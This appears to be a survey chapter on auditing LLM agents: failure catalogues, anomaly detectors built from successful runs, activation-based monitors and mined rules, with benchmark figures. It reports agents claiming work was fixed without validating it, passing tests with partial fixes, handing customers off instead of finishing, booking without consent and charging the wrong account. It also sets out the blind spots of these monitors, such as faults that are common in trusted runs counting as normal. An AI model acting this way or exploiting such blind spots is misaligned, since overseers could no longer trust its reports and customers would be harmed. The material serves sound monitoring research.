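ProbeAgent builds working test environments from benchmark tasks and runs the agent in them. For each failure, a language model describes what the agent did or failed to do, when, under what condition, and what it should have done instead. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the condition but change the subject, the data or the file format. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet and stops without saving the report. A sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the answer in a different format. If the agent again stops without saving, that supports the language model's explanation. Saving the file but getting the sum wrong doesn't count as the same failure.

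Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations this way. They drew no conclusion about 25 of them because they ran fewer than three siblings for each. Of the other 94, 20 recurred in at least two thirds of their siblings, 26 recurred less often and 48 never recurred. So about half of the 94 had no support beyond the original task. Some of these were probably wrong, and others may describe a mistake the agent makes only occasionally.

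The full collection covers 22 combinations of a model with the software that runs it. In 347 environments, ProbeAgent gathered 1,244 explained failures and sorted them by cause into 565 groups. A model then tried to write a description of each group that fit every failure in it and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it, and succeeded for 536 groups. One description, based on eight failures, covers agents that transfer a customer to a human, treat the job as done and skip the required closing steps. If the prompt lists those steps, a rule checker could also find each omission, but it wouldn't show that transfers tend to trigger them.

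Such descriptions are more specific than the usual categories. Huang and colleagues sorted 961 of the failures into eight fixed categories, and the "incomplete" category contained 264 failures from 163 different groups. An agent that repeatedly plans a tool call without making it needs a different fix from one that finishes the analysis but leaves out the file.

Two people checked 30 failures, each paired once with the description ProbeAgent had assigned to it and once with a similar description from another group. On average, they accepted 90 per cent of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83 per cent of the alternatives. These results are encouraging, but the sample included only failures that ProbeAgent had matched to a description. Agreement was 88.5 per cent in a larger automated check, but the same language model made and checked the assignments.

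The number of groups is a poor measure of how many ways agents can fail, because it depends on a setting for how similar the members of a group must be. With no similarity requirement, 650 of the 961 failures fell into one group. The strictest setting produced 665 groups, only 38 of which had more than one member. Even in the main analysis, 361 of the 565 groups contained a single failure, which is not enough to show a recurring pattern.

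Sibling tests also take a lot of work. ProbeAgent's checks rejected about two thirds of 1,451 attempts to build a test, often because the agent could have earned the reward through a shortcut. An auditor who has only old logs can group the failures but can't run the agent again.

### TraceProbe's catalogue for coding agents

A fixed catalogue avoids much of this variation. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceProbe, a tool that converts the logs of different coding agents into sequences of actions, using the same nine types for all of them: file read, file write, search, command, plan, navigate, fetch, reasoning, and starting a sub-agent. TraceProbe also labels each action's outcome, such as whether an edit survived to the end or the agent later overwrote it. Detectors with fixed thresholds then look for named patterns. The main detectors use no language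 model, so they always give the same result for the same trace.

The researchers ran five combinations of coding tool and model on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. Here are three of the detectors, with the share of runs in which each one fired:

| Detector | Rule | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or validation command between them | 56.1% | 41.1% |
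| Unsupported completion claim | The agent's last message contains a word like "fixed" or "done", but no validation command succeeded after its last edit to the source code | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| No final validation | No validation command after the last source edit and within the last five actions | 58.2% | 63.2% |

Search loops are the clearest warning sign in the catalogue, but still a weak one. Of the 2,500 runs, 685 failed. The search-loop detector flags about 384 of those and about 746 of the successes, so about 34 per cent of the flagged runs failed, compared with 27 per cent of all runs. Difficulty may explain much of that gap. Search loops appeared in 34 per cent of runs on easy tasks and 68 per cent on hard ones, and an agent facing a hard bug reads more and fails more often. Shu and colleagues therefore treat most of their detectors as signs of difficulty and don't claim that they predict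 failure.

Stopping without a final test was more common among successful runs than failed ones, though most programmers would call it bad practice. Perhaps some agents had tested earlier, or skipped the test when the fix was obvious. An auditor who had listed this pattern as a failure without checking would have flagged more than 1,100 successful runs.

Shu and colleagues then applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Search loops were again more common in failed runs. But five of the eight detectors that use no language model reversed their association with success or failure, although one of the five had fired almost equally often in successful and failed runs before. The detector for final validation was among the five, and now fired more often in failed runs. An auditor who applies a catalogue to a new application should therefore check each pattern against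 known outcomes in that application.

A catalogue is better suited to comparing agents. GPT-5.4 solved 78.4 per cent of the tasks in the coding tool Codex and 64.2 per cent in OpenCode. In the median run, 8.0 per cent of its actions failed in Codex and 17.6 per cent in OpenCode. Since the model is the same, a developer would have good reason to look first at how OpenCode presents its tools.

A detailed enough vocabulary of labels can also help an auditor find patterns that weren't on the list. The labelling system in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) gives each turn of a run several fixed labels. In one coding run, the combination of labels showed a pattern that no single label describes: the agent recognised that it needed to test its fix, realised that it couldn't run the server, and submitted the fix anyway.

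### Lucky passes in AgentLens

Patterns can also expose problems in successful runs. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for coding agents that reached a passing result through a poor process.

AgentLens labels each step an agent takes as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before, so reading a file counts as exploration at first but as verification once the agent has edited that file. AgentLens then merges at least five successful runs of the same task into a tree, in which each branch is a known way to solve it. It scores other runs of the task from 0 to 100, based on how well they match the tree and how orderly their steps are. If a passing run scores below 47, the researchers call it a "Lucky Pass".

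Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7 per cent) were lucky in this sense. The researchers sorted them into five groups:

| Group | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| A partial fix that the tests didn't catch | 41 |
| A short run with no verification | 19 |
| An unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The partial fixes matter most to the software's owner, because the bug may still be there even though the benchmark counts the task as solved. The 15 unusual but valid runs hardly belong in the table, because they are good work that scored badly for not resembling earlier successes.

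The figure of 10.7 per cent also depends on the threshold the researchers chose. They found the threshold that best separated passes from failures on a separate set of runs, using a different formula for the score. They then rounded that threshold up to 47 and applied it to the score that defines a Lucky Pass. Another reasonable choice could have given a noticeably different percentage.

The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because every model faced the same threshold. Lucky Passes made up 0.5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's successes, 18.7 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's and 23.2 per cent of GPT-4.1's.

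AgentLens needs several successful runs of an identical task. Benchmarks provide these, but most businesses don't have them. At an airline, for example, two customers rarely ask for exactly the same thing.

### MAST and the reliability of labels

The best-known hand-built catalogue is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they derived its categories by closely reading more than 200 traces from seven multi-agent systems. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the MAST dataset has since grown to 1,642 traces with labels from a language model. Some modes, such as stopping too early and failing to ask for clarification, also apply to a single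 agent, while others, such as ignoring another agent's input, do not.

MAST is still in regular use. For example, *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) used it to describe errors in systems of cooperating agents. But MAST's published frequencies have changed between revisions, as *Maat* (2026) notes, so percentages from older revisions should be used with care.

Newer systems also fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls MAST its closest predecessor, but adds modes for agents that keep information private from one another and drops three MAST modes that can't arise in that setting. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a group of forecasting agents drifted towards the midpoint of their opinions, a failure that matched no single MAST mode cleanly. Every fixed catalogue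 will eventually have this problem, because it contains only the failures its makers had seen or thought of.

MAST's failure modes also occur in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, "incorrect verification" appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. If half of all runs failed, 83 per cent of the runs with this label would be failures for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 65 per cent would be for GPT-OSS-120B.

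All such counts assume that whoever applies the labels does so consistently. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found fairly good agreement between a person and a language model on which kind of failure had occurred, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for cases from the literature and 0.81 for cases from GitHub. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) But an average can hide poor agreement on particular categories. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studied models' written reasoning rather than agents, had two LLM judges label the same 600 outputs. The judges agreed on 90 per cent of the outputs with no failure, but never agreed on the category in which one early error spreads unnoticed through the rest of the answer.

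A real but subtle pattern could therefore seem to become more or less common merely because the judge changed. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), also about reasoning, argues that researchers should establish that a category is reliable before they compare its rate across models. In that study, an apparent reasoning failure came from two problems that had lost an essential clause in translation. The models had correctly solved the translated versions, but the answer key was for the originals.

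### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Pattern detection is weakest against failures that are rare. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 5,000 runs and an auditor has 1,000 traces. The chance that the failure appears at all is

1 − (1 − 1/5000)^1000 ≈ 0.18.

One appearance isn't a pattern, and many clustering methods need a minimum number of similar cases before they report a group. Suppose the minimum is three. The expected number of cases in 1,000 runs is 0.2, so by the usual Poisson approximation the chance of at least three is

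1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent.

The chance of seeing at least three cases rises with the number of runs, reaching 95 per cent at about 31,500. An operator with 3,000 runs a day would collect that many in under two weeks, but by then the failure would have affected about six customers. A rule checker could flag the harmful action the first time it happened if a written rule covered it.

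An auditor that works in batches may miss a recurring failure even when the runs contain enough cases of it. Suppose ten runs out of 3,000 share a rare failure and a model reads the summaries 50 at a time. The ten cases will be scattered over 60 batches, and the chance that any batch contains three of them is only about 3 per cent. The model will probably see one odd run among 49 ordinary ones and leave it out of its list.

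### What summaries leave out

In Gym-Anything, the model that proposes patterns reads only summaries of the traces, so a detail the summaries omit can't become part of a pattern, however often it occurs. The $310 run might be summarised as "The agent found suitable flights, described an option, obtained consent and changed the booking." That is accurate but omits the $40 flight. If all 60 summaries are like this, the auditor will find a pattern of successful flight changes.

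The instructions for the later stages also matter. Aggarwal and colleagues banned the names of applications and buttons so that patterns would hold across 200 programs. That is sensible for a general study, but if an agent always confused two particular fields in a booking form, the ban would hide it. An airline with one agent should probably ask for such details instead.

*GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a system that improves agents for graphical interfaces, tells its analysing model which runs scored zero and requires it to identify the step at which each one stopped making progress. A second model groups the findings under the instruction "Default to ONE behavioral mode" and may split a group only under strict conditions. This suits a developer who wants a short list of things to fix. But a model that has to name a point of failure will name one even if the score was wrong, and defaulting to one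 group can merge problems that need different fixes. An auditor using this method and one using Gym-Anything's could produce different lists from the same traces.

Even a well-described pattern may not be a failure. Agents often succeed while showing a suspicious pattern, and they can fail in a way that resembles nothing else in the collection. Outcome labels help rank the patterns, but they aren't enough to determine which ones are bad. If the airline counts every completed booking as a success, offering only the expensive flight will appear to be common in successful runs, and a person who knows what passengers are owed will have to identify it as a defect.

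## The case for flagging runs that depart from successful ones

A failure that happens once in 5,000 runs is too rare to form a pattern, but the run may still differ noticeably from successful ones. Suppose the airline has kept records of 500 successful flight changes. In nearly all of them, the agent looked up one reservation, searched for flights and called `change_flight`. In a new run, it looks up the reservations of nine strangers before changing the customer's ticket. None of the three rules in the prompt forbids this, and perhaps no catalogue lists it. An auditor who compares the run with the 500 successful ones can flag it the first time it happens.

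To flag runs that depart from successful ones, an auditor needs only examples of successful runs. These are usually easier to collect than labelled failures. An airline, for example, can confirm that a booking exists and that the customer never complained, whereas silent failures are hard to find. Nobody has to write rules, label failures or list patterns. Most such methods also score every run, so a reviewer with limited time can start with the most unusual ones.

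### Anomaly detection in computer security

Security engineers have long faced a similar choice when detecting attacks on a network. Some intrusion detection systems compare traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, so they miss any attack that nobody has described. Others use anomaly detection, which means they learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. In principle, this lets them catch new attacks. A catalogue of agent failures works like a set of signatures, and comparing a run with successful ones is a form of anomaly detection.

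In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators of real networks used so few of the many machine-learning anomaly detectors that researchers had published. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. Ordinary traffic also varies so much that harmless novelties set off alarms, and each alarm takes up an analyst's time. An alarm shows only that some activity is unusual, while the operator needs to know whether it is an attack, a problem they called the "semantic gap". Good test data was also scarce.

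Not all of this applies equally to agents. A customer can always ask for something new, so an unusual run may be good service. But an agent with three tools has far fewer ways to act than a network of computers, so its normal behaviour may be easier to describe.

### The SILENT-Bench detector

Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench, a collection of τ-bench runs, to test whether a monitor can find silent failures without failure labels. Their detector uses the agent's activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text, taken from the final layer just before each action. For Llama-3.1-8B, the main agent in the tests, that is 4,096 numbers per step.

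The detector first computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of these numbers over trusted runs, meaning runs that the operator knows succeeded. If h_t is the list of activations at step t, the step's score is

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

where d is the length of the list and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. Dividing by √d puts models of different sizes on the same scale, and an ordinary step in a trusted run scores about 1. The run's score is its largest z_t, on the reasoning that a run is only as normal as its least normal step.

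This invented example uses two numbers per step instead of 4,096. The trusted means are 10 and 4, and the standard deviations are 2 and 1.

| Step | Activations | Standard deviations from the mean | z_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11, 4) | (0.5, 0) | 0.35 |
| 2 | (12, 3) | (1, −1) | 1.00 |
| 3 | (16, 8) | (3, 4) | 3.54 |

At step 3 the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by √2 gives 3.54, which becomes the score of the whole run. The detector then scores the trusted runs and sets the threshold at the value that 10 per cent of them exceed (two runs out of 20, for example). If the threshold were 2.1, the detector would flag the new run.

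The threshold limits false alarms on good runs but doesn't directly control how many failures the detector misses. The score also doesn't capture direction, so a step with activations (4, 0) would score 3.54 as well. Neither score distinguishes an agent that did something wrong from one that merely handled an unusual request, which is the semantic gap Sommer and Paxson describe.

The detector scores a run in about a millisecond and needs little data. On a smaller collection with 21 trusted runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that the AUROC barely changed when they built the reference from only five of them.

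### Results on 660 runs

The main test used 660 airline and retail runs. Only 64 succeeded, and these served as the trusted runs. Naagarajan and Streif left each trusted run out of the reference when scoring it, so that it was not compared with itself.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from trusted runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated tool calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
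| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Tool sequences absent from trusted runs | 0.619 |
| Distance of the agent's text from trusted runs | 0.551 |
| LLM judge, given no examples | 0.433 |

The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, labelled 99 per cent of the runs as failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore ranked the runs by the probability it assigned to failure, but the ranking was no better than chance. Some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end in the same polite hand-over to a human as a failed one. Another judge or prompt might do better.

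Activations scored highest, but step count did surprisingly well. On the airline tasks, activations scored 0.783 and step count 0.769. Most of the advantage came from the retail tasks, where activations scored 0.794 and step count 0.585. The significance tests that Naagarajan and Streif planned in advance compared activations with transcript length and text similarity, but not with step count, the strongest of the simple measures.

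Taking the largest score in a run also tends to give long runs higher scores. The maximum of 20 ordinary scores tends to be higher than the maximum of five, so a long run can look abnormal even if each of its steps is unremarkable. When Naagarajan and Streif statistically removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC for activations fell to 0.679, which is still clearly useful but closer to chance than the headline figure.

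Transcript length does not reliably indicate failure. Failed airline runs had longer transcripts than successful ones, while failed retail runs had slightly shorter ones. An auditor who flagged long retail runs because of the airline pattern would do worse than chance.

The score for text similarity depended heavily on which model simulated the customer. It was 0.805 in an earlier set of runs with GPT-4o as the customer, but fell to 0.547 with a local open model and the same agent. The score for activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810 after the same change. A text monitor may therefore work much better or much worse with real customers than with simulated ones.

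Activations were a weaker signal of failures that showed no outward sign. To test this, Naagarajan and Streif pooled other sets of runs and dropped every run with a tool error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. The AUROC was 0.624 (95 per cent interval 0.523 to 0.720), which they call the "honest headline" for such failures.

### Monitoring without access to activations

Most operators can't use the best signal in the table, because companies that sell access to closed models typically return text and tool calls but not activations. If the airline's agent runs on such a model, neither the airline nor an outside auditor can compute z_t. They would have to switch to an open-weight model on machines they control, or persuade the model's owner to do the scoring.

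Naagarajan and Streif allow for this by letting the detector drop activations and rely on text similarity and tool errors. Tool errors alone reached 0.684, though on a smaller collection of 165 runs. On the 660 runs, the best signal available from ordinary logs was the number of steps. This is easy to compute, but knowing that a run had 14 steps doesn't help a reviewer locate the failure.

### Runs with no decisive step

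A detector often cannot show a reviewer which step ruined a run, because no single step did. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run and checked, after every step, whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the required state. They counted a step as decisive if it made this impossible. Only 66 of the 596 failures (11 per cent) had such a step. In the other 530, the agent stopped or handed the customer over while it could still have completed the task.

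For failures of this second sort, the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run. Always picking the last step was therefore right 96 per cent of the time in retail runs. The detector, which picks the step with the largest z_t, was right 12 per cent of the time. On 38 failures where replay confirmed the decisive step, the best rule based only on position was right 44 per cent of the time, and random guessing was right 43 per cent of the time. High accuracy at locating failures can thus come entirely from where the labels are.

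With the same Llama agent, 36 per cent of failures in airline runs and 2 per cent in retail runs had a decisive step, compared with 87 per cent of GPT-4.1's failures on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. SILENT-Bench therefore mostly tests whether a monitor can detect when a small, weak agent has given up, and the results may not carry over to stronger agents. Naagarajan and Streif wanted to try the detector on τ²-bench too, but had too few representative successful runs to build a stable reference.

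### A stated rule for handing over to a human

Many of the agents that gave up did so by transferring the customer to a human. In one airline run, the agent looked up the customer's details and transferred her without making the change she needed. The tools returned no errors and the messages were courteous. The detector is also less accurate on runs where the agent gave up than on runs where it made a wrong change, with AUROCs of 0.763 and 0.902 in the smaller collection.

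The τ-bench policy tells the agent to transfer a customer if, and only if, the request falls outside what the agent can do. A rule checker could therefore test whether the agent had the tools and the permission to make the change, and flag the transfer if it did. This would help most with very short runs, such as another airline run in which the transfer was the agent's only action. A single step gives the activation detector little to measure, but a judge can still compare the customer's request with the list of tools.

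The checker has to extract the right rule, though. Sharma and colleagues print a transfer rule that AgentPex took from the airline prompt. It requires the agent to call the transfer tool first and then send a fixed sentence. An agent that gives up after one step can follow this rule exactly, so the checker also needs the condition for transferring.

Even then, the judge has to interpret the rest of the policy, because an agent that can't change a basic economy flight may be right to refuse. Some agents give up without transferring anyone, like the one that searched Thursday's flights and reported that it found nothing. This kind of check needs no activations and would probably catch a fair number of the 530 runs, but Naagarajan and Streif didn't test it, so it is unclear how many.

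### TraceAegis and rules learned from tool calls

An auditor with ordinary logs can also build a structure from normal runs and check whether new runs fit it. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this to catch agents that follow malicious instructions or receive corrupted tool results. It uses only the tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order.

One agent used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks a second tool which departments suit the patient, and collects a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may collect the orthopaedics checklist before the psychiatry one or after it. TraceAegis learns from such runs that the order doesn't matter, puts the two steps on the same level of a hierarchy, and splits each run into short units with one department each.

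A language model then describes the conditions under which each unit normally occurs. If one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain went to orthopaedics, the learned rule links either symptom to that department. The units in a new run must have appeared before, and their conditions must match the learned rules. An agent that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry may use a familiar sequence of tools, but it fails the second requirement.

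Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on this agent and on one that handles purchasing requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. The best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing, compared with 0.850 and 0.648 for the same language models without the learned structure. In a security exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers tampered with the sequence of steps. Liu and colleagues don't report how often it raised false alarms during that exercise.

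These figures look far better than SILENT-Bench's, but the task was easier. The agents followed fairly fixed workflows, and the researchers created the abnormal runs by adding malicious instructions or wrong mappings. An agent that fails on its own may not depart from the normal workflow. When the airline agent books the 7:10 flight without asking, it makes exactly the same tool calls as in the good run. TraceAegis doesn't check the messages to the customer, so it would be unable to detect that the customer never approved the booking.

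### Automata learned from traces

An automaton is a map of states and the permitted moves between them. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build one with a starting state and one state for each kind of activity, such as a particular tool call or a customer message. They add a move from one activity to another if the second ever directly followed the first in the traces. They drop any move that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

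In the airline's good runs, messages always come between `search_flights` and `change_flight`. An automaton built from those runs has no direct move between the two calls, so it would reject the run in which the agent books without asking. But if two of the original runs had skipped the question, the automaton would include the direct move and accept later breaches.

Cho and colleagues built automata for twelve public datasets, using both successful and failed runs. The automata were small, with between 7 and 43 states, which supports the idea that agents are easier to describe than network traffic. On average, they could follow at least 99.7 per cent of a new run's steps. They also rejected nearly all runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, which shows that they weren't simply accepting everything.

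But whether a run fitted the map predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Failing agents mostly make the same moves as successful ones. An automaton built only from successful runs might do somewhat better, since a similar signal in SILENT-Bench, based on tool sequences absent from trusted runs, reached 0.619.

Cho and colleagues needed more information to predict failures well, so they measured how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were and how improbable its moves were. A move that agents make half the time adds 1 bit of surprise, and one they make an eighth of the time adds 3 bits. A classifier trained on these measurements reached an AUROC of 0.941 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks and 0.799 on a set of coding runs. But training it required runs labelled as passes or failures, so an auditor who uses it loses the main advantage of working from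 good runs alone.

A simpler monitor, with two rules and no trained classifier, scored an F1 of 0.904 on the coding runs. Since 84 per cent of those runs failed, flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

Automata have one practical advantage over activations when the airline switches models. It could probably keep its automaton but would have to build a new activation reference. A single automaton built from the τ²-bench runs of four language models fitted each model's runs perfectly, apparently because the tools and setup determine most of the possible moves.

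### Faults that are common among successful runs

All these methods learn what is normal from earlier runs, so they treat a fault that is common in those runs as normal. This could easily happen, since Sharma and colleagues found that 83 per cent of Claude's perfect-outcome traces broke procedure. An operator who selected trusted runs by outcome would include nearly all of those breaches in the reference.

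Flagging runs that differ from successful ones can even penalise good behaviour. Suppose 80 of 100 trusted runs contain a message sent alongside a tool call, which the airline's prompt forbids. If we score each run 1 for breaking this rule and 0 for following it, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A new run that breaks the rule is (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5 standard deviations from the mean, and one that follows it is 0.8/0.4 = 2 standard deviations away. A detector that ranks runs by this distance would send the run that followed the rule to a reviewer first.

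TraceAegis has the same weakness. It prompts a language model to merge individual cases into general rules by keeping conditions that appear in most cases and removing outliers. The model can therefore turn a widespread mistake into a rule. It may also discard a rare but legitimate request, causing a false alarm the next time a customer makes it.

Naagarajan and Streif tested what happens when failures slip into the trusted set. When failed runs made up 30 per cent of it, the AUROC for activations barely changed, from 0.842 to 0.849. Most steps in a failed run are normal, so these runs barely shift the averages. The AUROC for text similarity fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The activation result is reassuring about stray failures, but the test doesn't cover a breach that most successful runs share. It counts any run with the right final database as a success, so a detector's score doesn't fall if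 it ignores such a breach.

Updating the reference can also hide failures. When Naagarajan and Streif changed only how randomly the agent chose its words, the old reference gave an AUROC of 0.793 and a new one 0.814, so operators have a reason to rebuild it after every change. But suppose an update makes the airline agent stop mentioning the cheapest flight, and customers keep booking. The first few of these runs may stand out, but such runs will no longer do so once the airline rebuilds the reference from recent bookings. It would be sensible to keep the old reference too and have someone read the runs that only the old one flags.

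## When no clean system prompt exists and the application is the specification

A person who reviews unusual runs still needs to know what the agent should have done, and the system prompt doesn't always help, because some developers assemble it at run time. A program might join a base text to a section for the customer's country, a few help articles and some notes on the account, so no single file holds the whole prompt and two runs can have different rules. Sharma and colleagues' AgentPex can handle this if the trace records the final prompt, because it extracts the rules afresh for every trace. If the trace omits the final prompt, the auditor has only the fragments.

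A company that sells an agent may keep its prompt secret, so an outside auditor sees only the messages and perhaps the tool calls. Other prompts are a single vague sentence, such as "Help customers with their orders", while the real rules are in the tools and the code behind them. When an agent builds or copies software, its prompt may cover how the agent should work but not what the new program should do. Those requirements are in a conversation with the user or in the program being copied.

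An extractor that accepts only explicit rules, as AgentPex does, returns little or nothing in these cases. "Help customers with their orders" contains no "must" or "never", so the only rules to extract are those in the tool definitions. If the extractor finds no rules, it can't report any violations, and an auditor could easily mistake that for compliance.

The alternative is to infer rules from the application's tool definitions, code, data and past runs. Software engineers call this specification mining.

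### Two refunds on one order

For example, a shop's agent might have that one-sentence prompt and a tool called `refund_order`. The tool takes an order number and an amount, and its description limits the amount to the order total. A customer who paid $200 complains about a damaged lamp, and the agent refunds $150. She complains again, and the agent refunds another $150.

Each call fits the tool definition, since 150 is less than 200. But the shop has now returned $300 on a $200 order. The rule that the agent seems to have broken is

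r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ T,

where the r's are the refunds on one order and T is what the customer paid. Nobody wrote this rule down, so the auditor has to look for it in the application:

| Source | What the auditor finds | Verdict on the second refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | A limit on each refund | Allowed |
| Code | A comparison of each amount with the order total, which ignores earlier refunds | Allowed, though the omission looks like an oversight |
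| Database | Several refunds per order, each with its amount | None, but it shows that the sum is $300 |
| Domain knowledge | Shops rarely return more than a customer paid | Probably wrong |
| Past runs | 180 orders with more than one refund, 177 of them within the order total | Unusual, so probably wrong |

The tool definition and the code are the most precise sources, and both lead to the wrong answer. Domain knowledge about shops in general supports the right answer, but this shop might also use the refund tool to pay compensation, which could explain the three exceptions among its past orders. Those exceptions could also be earlier cases of the same fault. If the agent had refunded too much from the start, the past runs would make the second refund look normal.

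An auditor also needs the database because related refunds can be in different traces. If the customer returns a week later for a second refund, neither trace shows anything wrong by itself, and the auditor has to look up the earlier refund to check the sum.

### Contradictions and common behaviour in code

Programmers were inferring unwritten rules long before agents existed. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues argued that the biggest obstacle to finding bugs is knowing which rules to check. Linux's rules had grown out of the uncoordinated work of hundreds or thousands of developers and were almost entirely undocumented. The researchers therefore looked for errors in the code without first establishing what was correct.

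They treated code as evidence of what its programmer believed, and called the beliefs that were certain MUST beliefs. Code that reads data through a pointer (a memory address) implies a belief that the pointer isn't null (empty). One Linux driver checked whether a pointer was null and, if it was, used that pointer to print an error message. The two lines contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, and a checker can report the error without determining which.

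MAY beliefs could be coincidences. If a program calls one function and then another, the two may always belong together or may just happen to occur together there. Engler and colleagues counted how often each such belief held. If it held in 999 cases out of 1,000, the one exception was probably an error and went near the top of the list for review. The two methods found hundreds of errors in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD, and many of them led to patches.

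In the refund example, 177 of the 180 orders support a MAY belief. A contradiction would be better evidence. Suppose the shop's accounting code raises an error whenever an order's revenue is negative. Whoever wrote it evidently believed that refunds never exceed the order total, but the refund tool allows them to. The auditor can report that conflict to the shop even if it has happened only once.

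Reading code also covers situations that have never arisen. Engler and colleagues contrasted their method with Daikon, a program that infers rules from software as it runs and so learns only from executed paths. Structures learned from an agent's past runs, such as the automata of Cho and colleagues, have the same limit. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists mining temporal-logic formulas from traces labelled safe or unsafe as an open research goal. An agent's code is only part of the evidence, though, because a language model makes many of the decisions that a programmer would once have written out.

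### How AgenTest mines its rules

*AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies specification mining to agents that use tools. In its opening example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The prompt requires the agent to identify the customer and the tool requires a reservation number, but neither requires the reservation to belong to the customer.

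Their tool, AgenTest, collects rules from three sources and then filters them:

1. From the tool definitions, a language model extracts limits on arguments and on the order of calls. If one tool needs an input that only another tool can supply, the other tool must come first. A separate check drops this requirement if the customer could supply the input herself. (AgentRx, a system for diagnosing failed runs, also derives constraints from tool definitions.)
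2. From the system prompt, the model extracts rules and attaches a supporting quotation to each. AgenTest then finds the passages that no rule quotes and asks the model whether they contain a rule it missed. It also looks for rules that apply more widely than their place in the prompt suggests. A demand for confirmation in the section on flight changes may also cover baggage, but the model must support that with a quotation too, and AgenTest checks the quotation against the source.
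3. From its general knowledge of the domain, the model proposes rules that nobody wrote. For each tool it considers the argument values, whether the affected object exists and belongs to the customer, which steps should come first, and how the agent should behave. It then considers several calls together, looking for acceptable calls that jointly exceed a limit, actions that make a later call invalid, and attempts to use something already closed. The double refund is a case of acceptable calls exceeding a limit.
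4. AgenTest merges duplicates and tests whether the remaining domain rules apply to this agent. For every limit, status or condition in a rule, the model must name the database field, tool parameter or prompt sentence that defines it, and ordinary code confirms that it exists. The rule "all passengers must be eligible to travel on the selected flight" fails this test, because the airline's data has no notion of eligibility.

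The fourth step protects against rules that no trace could violate, but it doesn't establish that the owner wants a rule. A ban on refunds above $100 would pass this step because orders and refund amounts both exist, even if the shop has no such limit.

### From a rule to a test

A mined rule is often too broad to test in one go. The airline allows a customer to cancel if she booked within the last 24 hours (C₁), if the airline cancelled the flight (C₂), if she has a business ticket (C₃), or if her insurance covers the reason (C₄). Cancellation is therefore allowed when

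C = C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ C₃ ∨ C₄

is true, and forbidden only when all four conditions are false:

¬C = ¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ ∧ ¬C₄.

A tester who made only C₁ false might pick a customer with a business ticket and then blame the agent for a cancellation the policy allows. AgenTest avoids this by negating the whole condition. The insurance condition can fail in two ways, because the customer may have no insurance or her insurance may not cover the reason for cancelling. The rule therefore produces four scenarios in which the agent may cancel and two in which it must not.

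AgenTest writes each scenario in Given–When–Then form. The refund rule could become "Given a $200 order on which the shop has already refunded $150, when the customer asks for another $150, then the agent must not refund more than $50."

To run a test, AgenTest finds database records that satisfy the "given" part, or edits some until they do, and sets up a simulated customer to make the request. It then varies the customer's behaviour, drawing on 67 strategies. For example, the customer might agree to a change before the agent has listed the details, or ask for something on another person's account. Ordinary code checks the tool calls and the database, while an LLM judge checks the conversation. The judge must support its verdict with a quotation from the trace, and AgenTest leaves the question undecided if the quotation doesn't appear there.

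### Wrong rules and real faults

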